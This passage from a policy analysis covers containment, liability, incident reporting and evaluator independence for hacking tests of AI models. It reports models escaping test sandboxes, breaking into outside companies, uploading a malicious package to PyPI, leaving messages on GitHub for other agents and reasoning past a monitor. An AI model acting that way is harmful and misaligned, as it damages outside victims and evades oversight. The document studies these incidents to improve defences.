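A victim can sue under the CFAA for damage or loss, including the cost of investigating a break-in, but usually only if the loss reaches $5,000 within a year. The victim also has to show a violation, which again raises the problem of intent. The CFAA bars claims based on the negligent design of software, and a testing firm might argue that this covers a faulty test environment.

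An ordinary negligence claim looks more promising. According to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, victims would have to show that whoever created, tested or deployed the model failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Irregular would struggle to defend the missing network check, which would have cost almost nothing. It could more plausibly argue that the harm was hard to foresee in January 2026, though a firm that made the same mistake today could not. The victim might also struggle to recover purely financial losses, because many US courts restrict negligence claims for them.

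The developer could also owe money. Law professor Anat Lior, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks that frontier labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. In Anthropic's incidents, both companies made choices that contributed to the harm.

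How a court divides the loss could matter a great deal to a firm with about 50 employees. Suppose a break-in costs the victim $2 million, and a court finds the tester 70% at fault and the developer 30%. In some places each would pay only its own share, so the tester would owe $1.4 million, and the victim would bear whatever part of that the tester couldn't pay. In others the victim could collect the full $2 million from the developer, which would then have to recover the tester's share. The contract between the two companies may require one to cover the other's losses, but it can't take away the victim's right to sue.

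A breach of a website's terms may be easier to prove. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggests that this could be the most immediate basis for a legal claim in AISI's case, where GitHub reportedly confirmed that the agent had violated its terms. Mythos 5's upload of malware to PyPI raises the same issue. Such a claim helps the platform more than it helps the companies whose data a model has read.

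### Who has to report an incident?

California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's limit will be 72 hours. California's definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, but it also includes some cases of a model deceiving its developer. Stolen credentials and a few hundred exposed database rows probably don't meet that definition, so SB 53 probably did not require Google to report Gemini's three break-ins.

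The EU Code could have applied to Google. Signatories agree to send the EU's AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Gemini reportedly took nothing, so Google could argue that the breaches weren't serious. These reports are not normally public, so Google's seven weeks of public silence isn't evidence that it didn't file one.

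All these duties fall on the developer. If a testing firm discovers a problem before the developer does, it has to tell the developer only if their contract requires it, and the deadline for the official report may not start running until the developer knows. But California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so a testing firm could go directly to the state if its confidentiality agreement allowed it.

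The victims are in a worse position. Data-breach laws generally require the company that holds personal data to tell the people affected, but this only works if the company knows about the breach, and at least two of Anthropic's victims did not. Lowenstein Sandler points out that the party that caused the harm also held the main evidence of it, and advises companies to check whether their contracts with AI suppliers require notice of such incidents. This advice can't help a business that has never dealt with the tester or the developer, which may well be true of Irregular's victims.

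### Is anyone investigating?

Most of the known official action concerns OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Irregular. On 4 August 2026, a group of State attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI to preserve its records and wrote that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that California opened an investigation in September and had served its own subpoena by early October. It also mentions reports that the US Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

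No official investigation of Irregular appears to be public, nor does any lawsuit by an organisation that models attacked during Irregular's tests. Some victims may have settled privately or still be deciding what to do. Others may not know enough to sue, since only the companies responsible have the full logs.

### The gaps

| Issue | Closest existing rule | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sealing the test network | The EU Code's condition that evaluators have suitable security protocols | Any stated containment standard or duty to check the network |
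| Proving that the tester is secure | ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2, if a client asks | A guarantee that the audit covers the test networks |
| Guarding an unreleased model | The unpublished US framework | Clarity about whether it covers private testers |
| Reporting to a regulator | The EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A duty on the tester itself |
| Telling the victim | Data-breach laws, which generally address the victim | A clear duty on the tester or developer that caused the breach |
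| Punishing a reckless test | US and UK computer-crime law | An offence that fits when nobody intended the access |
| Compensating the victim | Negligence law | A court ruling on how testers and developers share the loss |

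## What security practices are testers now asked to follow?

Since the break-ins became public, one developer and government bodies in three countries have described how to contain a model during a hacking test. Anthropic published practices for its outside partners on 31 August 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described changes to its own testing on 1 October. In the US, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) in mid-October. Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) on 12 November. The advice is mostly good, but none of it is legally binding.

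CISA, one of the three agencies, leads the defence of US civilian government networks. The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI. Their guidance is for anyone who trains or evaluates highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, which includes both Irregular and its clients. According to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026), the practices especially concern unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. The Australian guidance is for a wider audience, including companies trying out AI agents for their own cyber defence.

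### Keeping the model offline

Anthropic now asks partners to run hacking tests without internet access by default. The sandbox's only outside connection should be to the model's API, the service through which a tester sends prompts and receives replies, and the keys to that service should stay outside the sandbox. This restriction addresses the open internet connection in Irregular's tests. It also makes a badly chosen name harmless, because if the imaginary bakery shared its name with a real one, a request to the real bakery's website would fail.

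Some testers already use software that suits this arrangement. AISI says its testing tool, Inspect, runs outside the sandbox and sends in the model's commands. The sandbox therefore doesn't need its own connection to the model.

The US agencies are less strict. They recommend limiting an agent's network access, where possible with an allowlist (a list of the only addresses it may contact), and sending any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. A model could still misuse an allowed site. If a tester allowed PyPI so that a model could download tools, the tester would also have to block uploads, or the model could publish a malicious package, as Mythos 5 did.

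AISI has changed its position the most. It used to allow internet access as standard in its cyber ranges, although it had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It now requires a justification for each decision to connect a model to the internet. AISI admits that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A tester could avoid this mistake by reconsidering internet access for every new model.

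Anthropic also allows exceptions, but only after working out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. This condition is hard to meet because hacking tests produce a lot of activity that looks suspicious.

### Checking the sandbox and the task

Anthropic asks partners to verify the network configuration before every evaluation. This check would have revealed the open connection, which neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about. But one evaluation can include thousands of runs, and somebody may change a setting partway through. If a firm did 5,000 runs, 140 at a time, a 10-second check before each run would add only about six minutes to a job that takes three days.

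Testers can find an open connection with a simple web request, but this won't reveal an unknown flaw in a sandbox that looks sealed. OpenAI's models escaped through such a flaw before they attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic therefore asks partners to have the model attack the sandbox before the real test. The model first studies the configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise closely, and the sandbox should have no internet access and ideally sit inside a second sandbox.

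The US agencies likewise recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them. They say AI should be used for this only where an agent that exceeded its scope could not harm critical systems. They also advise designing security on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

These rehearsals can't show that a sandbox is secure. If a model makes 100 independent attempts and never escapes, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 5,000 similar attempts would produce about 150 escapes. Ordinary runs should produce far fewer, since the model has a different goal, but a short rehearsal is still weak evidence about a rare event. Anthropic acknowledges the problem of scale and says partners should ideally do this testing at length.

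Anthropic also wants partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle, because agents often look for another way to finish when a task is impossible or a target is unreachable. AISI has added checks that its tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. This standard is slightly higher, because a task might be solvable only in a way its designers never planned.

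In Incident C, the target shut down after 24 hours, so the tester would have had to confirm that it stayed available as well as check it at the start. Tests on real products, such as FrontierCyber, can't fully meet Anthropic's condition, because there may be nobody who knows whether a challenge is solvable. Anthropic does not discuss this case. One partial remedy is to tell the model that it may give up without penalty. This worked in Anthropic's re-runs of Incident C, but Anthropic has not included it in its practices for partners.

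### Telling the model its limits

Anthropic asks testers to state in every prompt the permitted targets and actions and the limits of the network. It wants these limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access".

In Irregular's tests, the false claim gave models a reason to think that real web pages were simulated. But an instruction to stay offline still applies if a configuration error leaves the network open.

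The US agencies also recommend clear instructions about scope and "rules of engagement", the limits that human security testers agree with a client before they start. AISI's prompts had not covered use of the open internet or deception. It said such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training.

The Australian Signals Directorate also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Experiments after the incidents support this warning, since even a direct order not to attack didn't always stop Mythos 5. A better prompt can reduce how often a model tests the sandbox, but over thousands of runs the sandbox still has to be secure enough to contain the model.

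### Watching the run and stopping it

Anthropic wants evaluators to continuously monitor the model's written reasoning, actions and network traffic during each run. The monitor can be another AI model or a set of fixed rules, but it must be set up with the scope of the exercise. If the model goes outside that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. Irregular's open connection went unnoticed for months partly because nobody was monitoring runs this way.

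AISI was using general security monitoring, which detected unusual traffic after the fact. It has since introduced monitoring designed for evaluations, which can flag or block an action as it happens.

Ending a run after a violation can be too late. Mythos 5's malicious package stayed on PyPI for about an hour, and stopping the model as soon as it finished uploading would not have removed it. Anthropic is stricter in its own tests, where a new classifier detects attempts to escape or unexpected internet access and blocks the action before the computer carries it out, then ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic should probably ask its partners to do the same, at least for actions that affect the outside world.

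The US agencies recommend deciding in advance how to respond to particular situations and automating the response. They want testers to be able to block or terminate an agent quickly, and they want testers to check that the monitors work and are secure. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rehearsing emergency shutdowns, so that operators find out before an incident if the stop command fails.

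*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the US agencies caution against relying on AI alone to monitor AI. But Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI for this work because there was too much data for people to read. Fixed rules about network traffic are a useful supplement. A model may persuade an AI monitor that the internet is simulated, as Mythos 5's reasoning did in one of Anthropic's trials, but a rule that blocks all public addresses applies regardless of the model's reasoning.

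To keep agents from helping each other, the US agencies also recommend using fresh infrastructure for each run where possible, restricting communication between agents, and looking for places where an agent could leave something for later. Wiping the test machines after each run would not have removed the messages that one of AISI's agents left for others on GitHub, because they were on a public site. To prevent them, AISI would have had to block or closely control access to GitHub.

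### Telling victims and governments

Anthropic's practices call for partners to alert a person when a run leaves its scope, but they don't cover what happens next, including whether to notify the victim, a government or Anthropic itself. Anthropic's contracts may cover this, but they are not public.

The US agencies give reporting much more attention. Three of their ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. They also recommend setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. This could help a company that notices an intrusion and traces it to a tester, although the two victims that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed one.

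The agencies define an incident fairly broadly. An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the limits its operator set, whether or not those limits were explicit or an outsider was affected. Gemini's entry into three companies' systems seems to qualify, though Google might argue that the actions were not "significant". The agencies ask each organisation to score severity itself and list a scoring system as an area for future work, so two testers could still rate the same event differently.

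The agencies also define a near-miss, an event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An open connection that a tester found before any model misused it would probably count. Records of near-misses would be valuable because the known break-ins may be only a small part of the problem. Johnson writes that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. This estimate is speculative, but refuting it would require better records.

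AISI's response to its own incident is a good example of what notification can involve. It told GitHub before publishing, worked with the company to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted, and got in touch with other affected parties.

### How do the documents compare?

The Australian column in this table covers the guidance's summary and key actions.

| Control | Anthropic's partner practices | AISI's own changes | US key practices | Australian guidance |
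|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Off by default, with agreed exceptions | Allowed only with a justification, under tighter controls | Limited, with a strict allowlist where possible | Consider how agents could misuse network access |
| Credentials | API keys kept outside the sandbox | Not among its three main commitments | Access only to what the task requires | Short-lived and quick to revoke |
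| Checking containment | Verify before every evaluation; have the model try to escape | Design each test on the assumption that a model may exceed its remit | Attack the controls before use; verify again before resuming | Model the threats and fix vulnerabilities |
| Solvable task | Yes, in principle | Yes, by the intended route | Not among the technical controls | Not among the key actions |
| Scope | In every prompt, as instructions | Missing instructions identified as a possible cause | Clear scope and rules of engagement | Don't rely solely on prompts |
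| Live monitoring | End a run that leaves its scope | Flag or block actions as they happen | Block, contain or terminate quickly | Human oversight and tested shutdown procedures |
| Outside review | Not required of partners | METR review of the incident planned | Independent auditors and evaluators | Not among the key actions |
| Reporting | No duty to notify anyone outside the test | Told GitHub and other affected parties | Notify victims and government; inform the public | Plan for incident response |

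Anthropic gives the most detailed instructions for preventing a break-in, but the US agencies give more guidance on responding to one. A testing firm could follow both without much conflict. If it followed only Anthropic's, it might contain its test well but have no plan for contacting a victim.

### Who has to comply, and who checks?

Anthropic's practices are the most binding in practice because Anthropic controls access to its models. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the practices, and it resumed outside hacking tests with them in place. It says it also follows them internally. Customers using models with normal safeguards are exempt.

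Anthropic does not name anyone to check that partners comply, and it states no penalty for a breach. It could presumably withdraw a partner's access. But a developer that needs test results before a launch has a reason to overlook a minor violation, and it may not learn of a violation that causes no visible harm.

AISI's changes apply only to AISI. In August it said it intended to have METR independently review its incident, and the two were still working out what the review would cover. If AISI breaks its own commitments, the consequences would probably be political or reputational. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that the institute does not seek to mandate requirements for developers, but hopes to help establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. The work supports the UK prime minister's September commitment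 to principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely.

The US practices are voluntary, with no direct penalty for ignoring them, but they contain the clearest call for outside checks on organisations. According to Johnson, they recommend that companies become more open to independent auditors, who would assess their controls and monitoring. Critics quoted in his reporting object that Anthropic and OpenAI already rely too heavily on a few little-known research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they don't use established cybersecurity firms. Both Anthropic and AISI, for example, chose METR to review their incidents.

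The US agencies also want executives to be briefed on the risks and then be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. The Australian Signals Directorate addresses its guidance mainly to the senior leaders who authorise and govern hacking tests. A tester faces no penalty just for ignoring this guidance. Giving senior people these decisions could still help, because an engineer working to a launch deadline may not have the authority to delay a test.

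A common international standard is some way off. Australia, the UK and the US belong to a ten-member network that works on AI measurement. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first best-practice document on 23 July, the day Anthropic began the review that uncovered the Irregular incidents. The document's next version could combine the new containment advice.

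### Have OpenAI's review and Irregular's white paper appeared?

On 4 August, OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing in the coming weeks. The topics included how to identify risky evaluations, when to allow internet access or reduced safeguards, how to handle credentials, when to stop a run, and how to notify people of an incident. OpenAI also promised to bring together national AI institutes, evaluators and other developers to work on shared practices.

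OpenAI had published principles for third-party assessments by the end of September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) links to them, but in connection with a different promise, made by frontier companies, to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The principles may also reflect the August review, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a separate account of that review's findings.

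Irregular's white paper on containment and safe testing does not appear to have been released by early December, four months after OpenAI mentioned it. OpenAI said it would contribute to the paper and wanted to share the findings with others. Until the paper is released, outsiders have no detailed standard from Irregular and can compare its promises only with standards written by others.

### What does tighter containment cost?

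The most obvious drawback of testing models offline is that the tests are less realistic, which is why AISI had connected its models to the internet. Testers can recover some realism by copying common tools and reference material into the sandbox, though they can't predict everything a model might look for. AISI's answer is to use finer controls that preserve the realism a test needs, while Anthropic's is to consider exceptions case by case. Neither has published figures showing how much a model's score falls when it works offline.

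Live monitoring can also distort results, especially in long tests. Suppose a monitor wrongly ends a run once every 2,000 actions on average, and its mistakes are independent. A run of 300 actions would have an 86% chance of avoiding a false stop (0.9995^300). A run of 1,900 actions, about the length of the longest one in Anthropic's incidents, would have a 39% chance. The model could therefore look much worse at long attacks than it is. A tester could reduce this problem by pausing the run while a person checks the alarm, but someone would have to be available day and night.

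The changes have also caused delays. AISI stopped its affected tests on 28 July and could resume most evaluation work only around 1 October, about nine weeks later. Anthropic's outside hacking tests were on hold for up to 39 days. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra on 7 August until it could meet stricter security requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. It also slowed testing and put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. OpenAI's delays followed the Hugging Face break-in and concern about Astra's hacking ability, so they don't directly show how much delay better outside testing causes. OpenAI published Astra's system card in September, which suggests the pause on that model was fairly short.

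Much of this work had to be done only once, but some of it will recur with every model. Anthropic wants the model being tested to attack the sandbox first, and a testing firm can't start that until it receives the model. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours for the whole job. If this rehearsal took 12 hours, it would use between a sixth and a quarter of that time. The firm could rehearse earlier with an older model, but a newer one might find a flaw that the older one missed. More time would be the simplest solution, but Anthropic does not promise partners any.

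Small evaluators have the hardest time paying for these practices. AISI committed several teams to its changes and had support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers, three times Irregular's entire staff, to security, reliability and privacy work as part of a wider security effort that began in April. A five-person university group couldn't do anything comparable, so strict requirements might leave developers with even fewer evaluators to choose from.

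Some measures can lighten the burden. AISI has published its sandbox tools as open-source software and helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's testing centre adopt them. Anthropic says it will keep refining its practices in consultation with partners. The US agencies note that some of their practices may apply only to incidents above a certain severity. Shared tools seem the most useful of these for a small group, which would otherwise have to build a secure sandbox from scratch. The group would still need to configure the tools correctly and check the result, and a flaw in widely shared software could affect many evaluators at once.

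## Can a firm paid by developers test their models impartially?

A well-sealed test can still give a misleading result if the tester wants to please its client. A paid firm may resist that temptation, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it has. The specialists who criticised Irregular in August accused it of carelessness and spin, not of altering scores. But the best evidence from another field is a randomised trial in India, in which pollution auditors often reported false readings when factories chose and paid them. They were much more honest when somebody else assigned, paid and checked them.

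### How could money bias a test?

The crudest way for a developer to bias a tester would be to pay only for a good result. OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on an assessment's findings. It offers all its outside assessors compensation, in cash or subsidised use of its models, though some decline it.

A fixed fee doesn't remove a testing firm's incentive to win repeat business. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer releases four models a year and pays a firm $500,000 to test each one. The firm is paid even if its report is unwelcome, but it may be risking $2 million a year in future work.

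The firm wouldn't have to falsify anything to avoid that risk, because designing a test involves many judgement calls. For example, a model that solves a task in 20% of attempts will probably solve it at least once in ten tries, but has only a 49% chance of doing so in three. A tester in a hurry could reasonably choose three, and the model would look much less dangerous.

Commercial pressure could bias a hacking test in either direction. A low score makes it easier to release a model without costly safeguards. But a high score may impress security teams that want to use the model for defence, and a security firm may win more work when models look dangerous. These pressures might partly cancel out, but it would be unwise to count on that.

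Irregular also helps developers train safer models, and Globes reports that it works on preventing rivals from copying a model's abilities through repeated queries. If Irregular helped train a model to refuse hacking requests and then tested those refusals, it would be evaluating its own work. It is unclear whether the firm has done both for the same model.

At least one of Irregular's investors has a tie to Google, a client. Globes lists Assaf Rappaport among the investors in Irregular's $80 million funding round in September 2025. Rappaport is the chief executive of Wiz, a security company that Google agreed to buy that year. A reader of an Irregular report on a Google model would want to know about this tie, though it doesn't show that an investor has influenced a result.

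Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm of about 50 people with a few very large clients could easily fail the second condition. But the announcement is about evaluators with deep access to Anthropic's information, such as METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic may not apply the same conditions to a contractor that builds tests.

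### Who controls what the public learns?

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers may publish research based on their work only if the use is non-commercial, reveals nothing confidential, and has OpenAI's written approval. The definition of "confidential" covers the tester's own work product, anything an unreleased model produces, and the terms of the contract.

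OpenAI says it reviews testers' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published contract excerpts don't limit its approval to those grounds. Unless another part of the contract does, OpenAI could block a report for being embarrassing. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative and does not say which testers agreed to them, so Irregular's terms may differ. Irregular did publish an assessment of GPT-5 after OpenAI's review.

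Some of the restrictions expire. The terms in one excerpt end confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempt non-commercial research on versions that OpenAI has already released. But two years is a long time in this field, and findings about an unreleased model are most useful before the developer decides whether to release it.

A developer that controls publication can mislead the public even if every published report is accurate. Suppose ten testers examine a model, three find something alarming, and the developer approves only the other seven reports. The public would get the false impression that no tester found anything alarming.

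For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR got better terms from Anthropic. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Because METR could report this, readers could at least see that they were taking much of the argument on trust. A testing firm could ask for the same right without exposing any of its client's secrets.

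A developer can also influence the result through the access it gives the tester. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the evaluator's independence. Even an honest tester can miss some of a model's abilities if the deadline is tight.

### Does refusing payment solve the problem?

METR relies mainly on donations, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. But it accepts a significant amount of free model use from developers.

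This policy removes the fee, but METR still can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access, and a developer might not invite a harsh critic back. METR is also connected to developers through its staff. Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to compete with frontier developers to hire the people it needs. Some of its staff may later want jobs at those companies.

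METR also lists AISI as a funder, and AISI plans to have METR review its testing accident. METR has many other donors, so it could probably risk displeasing AISI. But METR should disclose the funding in the review, since it would refuse similar support from a developer.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues more broadly that many non-profit evaluators have close ties to the AI industry through wealthy donors and staff who move between the two.

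Evaluators have their own standard for independence, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, published it in December 2025. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the Forum. Under the standard, which comes with a checklist, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters.

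*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies several gaps in AEF-1. One checklist question covers only staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, so it misses anyone who left one of those companies last month or has a job offer from one. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about the previous 48 months. One person on METR's Anthropic assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR could correctly answer "No" on the checklist. Bak-Coleman learned of the job discussions from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist required.

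AEF-1 also forbids the developer under test from controlling the evaluator. It does not expressly forbid a rival developer from doing so, although the evaluator must disclose a rival's equity stake. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, an interpretability company that Anthropic invested in during 2025 and that OpenAI chose as an assessor in November 2026. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

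A time limit would easily close the gap over recent employment. An evaluator's hope of future access is much harder to deal with, because disclosing that hope doesn't remove it.

A commercial firm might satisfy AEF-1's rule on control even if one developer provided most of its revenue, since a large customer doesn't necessarily control its supplier. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, is stricter. It covers evaluators who work inside a developer with access like that of senior staff. Under its conditions, they should have full editorial control, no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, and funding that is secure even if their findings are unflattering. Irregular's work on training models might be significant enough to break the condition on other business.

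### Why hire a commercial firm at all?

Building a realistic company network takes skilled engineers, and developers want results within days. A firm with paying clients can keep those engineers on staff between releases. Donations are less dependable. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small to sustain the field.

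Developers also need accurate results for their own decisions. If a test understates a model's hacking ability, the developer may release the model with weak safeguards and then face the damage and lawsuits. An overstated result may lead the developer to restrict a useful product unnecessarily. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra, which was more alarming than Irregular's results alone suggested, is some evidence that a developer will act on bad news.

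This is a good reason to expect accurate private reports, but a weaker reason to expect accuracy in what the developer publishes. A developer can use an alarming report to choose its safeguards while giving the public a milder summary. Bias is therefore probably a greater risk in the developer's public summary than in the firm's test results.

### What happened when auditors no longer answered to their clients?

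*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
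| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees; in the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 depending on accuracy |
| Back-checks | None that affected the auditor | Unannounced, on a random 20% of readings |

For a back-check, a separate technical team measured the same pollutants at the same place, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers also back-checked some plants that were under the usual system, without telling the auditors, to compare the two groups.

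Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, probably because they would attract less attention there than very low ones. The average fee was also too low to cover a proper audit at most plants, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, a drop of 23 percentage points. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using better firms. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their pollution.

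Gujarat's usual audit system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed certification every two years, the regulator could disqualify them for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends rotating evaluators to keep them from becoming too close to a developer. Rotation may help, but plants in Gujarat still chose their next auditor, so auditors still benefited from a reputation for leniency.

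Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They found non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if nobody checked the readings, a plant could still bribe a better-paid auditor.

The comparison with hacking tests is loose. A Gujarat plant wanted a low pollution reading to show a regulator that could shut it down, whereas a developer has its own reasons to want accurate results. More than 30 audit firms took part each year, but very few organizations can run advanced hacking tests, so random assignment might mean choosing between two or three. The trial measured how honestly auditors reported and how much the plants polluted, so it doesn't show whether similar reforms would make a tester's sandbox more secure.

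Back-checks are probably the easiest part to copy. A second evaluator could re-run 20% of Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, or about 45 of its 226 challenges, using the same harness and number of attempts. With so few challenges, chance could shift the score by several percentage points, so the re-run would catch large errors better than small ones. It would also give another organisation access to an unreleased model and possibly to unpatched flaws. A back-check of the sandbox would be cheaper and safer, because an inspector could arrive unannounced and try to load a public web page from inside the sandbox.

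Central payment is harder to arrange. The plan in Tech Policy Press would have frontier companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, which their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would help start. This would weaken the financial link between each developer and its tester. But if the Forum also chose the testers, developers would still be choosing them collectively. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that an independent body handle the funding instead, which is closer to the Gujarat design.

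### Is it safer for developers to share a tester?

Sharing a tester has advantages. Few people can build good hacking tests, and a single firm can put its best engineers on one network instead of spreading them over four. It can also run the same tasks on every developer's models, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could easily do for the other's unreleased models. The comparison would need the same harness and settings for every model, and under terms like OpenAI's, the firm would need permission to publish the results before release.

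The drawback is that one fault can affect every client. Suppose, for illustration, that each testing firm has a 10% chance per year of a serious containment fault and that faults at different firms are independent. If four developers each use a different firm, the chance of at least one fault in a year is about 34%, but each fault affects one developer. If they all use the same firm, the chance is 10%, but the fault affects all four. The average number of affected developers is 0.4 per year in both cases.

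Sharing a tester therefore makes accidents less frequent but larger. A large accident can also interrupt testing across the industry. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests in July, and Irregular paused the affected tests for OpenAI. If every developer lost its tester just before a launch, each would have to delay the launch or release its model with less evidence about its hacking ability.

A shared measurement error could be harder to notice than an open connection. If Irregular's tasks missed an important kind of attack, all its clients would underestimate their models' hacking ability in the same way, and no other firm's results would reveal the error. Developers could reduce this risk by having a second evaluator test some models, even if Irregular did most of the testing.

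The scarcity of testers also affects their independence. Irregular says it lost no clients after the incidents, which suggests that developers would find the firm hard to replace. A firm in that position can deliver bad news with less fear of losing the contract, but it also has less to fear from doing careless work.

### Must a testing firm warn its other clients?

Irregular warned the other affected developers within days of hearing about the fault from Anthropic. But Anthropic was about to publish, so Irregular could hardly have kept the fault secret. A better test of a firm's honesty would be whether it told its clients about a fault that it had found itself and quickly fixed, since that would mean admitting to all of them that their past tests had been unsafe.

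The AI laws and voluntary practices that now apply to testing don't clearly require such a warning. A contract could, and a court might decide that a careful firm would have given one. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that conventional security testing has rules about whom to tell of a flaw and when, but that it was unclear whom to tell when a flaw in an AI service affected both the developer and the companies using it. A fault in a shared test environment raises a similar question about whom to tell.

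Confidentiality could make a warning less useful. Under terms like OpenAI's, a firm could probably tell other clients that its network had been open, because that is a fact about its own equipment, but it might need permission to share anything from the transcripts. In the test where the company's name matched a real one, other developers needed to know which real website to search for in their logs. Irregular had chosen the name, so it could presumably tell them. But Claude came up with the malicious package in Incident A, so Irregular might have needed Anthropic's consent to suggest that others look for uploads to PyPI.

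Developers could settle this in advance with contracts that require a testing firm to report any containment fault in a shared test within, say, 24 hours. The report would list the affected tests and dates but not name the client whose model exposed the fault. Testing firms have so few clients that the others might guess which one it was. But a developer that refused the clause for that reason could hardly expect a warning when another client's test exposed a fault.

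## How would accreditation of testing firms work?

Accreditation is a recognised authority's finding that a firm is competent to do a particular kind of work. It has long existed for laboratories and for penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. A similar scheme for AI testing firms would probably have caught Irregular's open connection if it had required the firm to request a public web page from inside each sandbox before a test. Irregular might well have passed a scheme that required only a written procedure for sealing the network.

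### From a written standard to a suspension

The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) is the UK's national accreditation body. It must itself follow a standard, ISO/IEC 17011, according to its customer agreement (UKAS, 2022).

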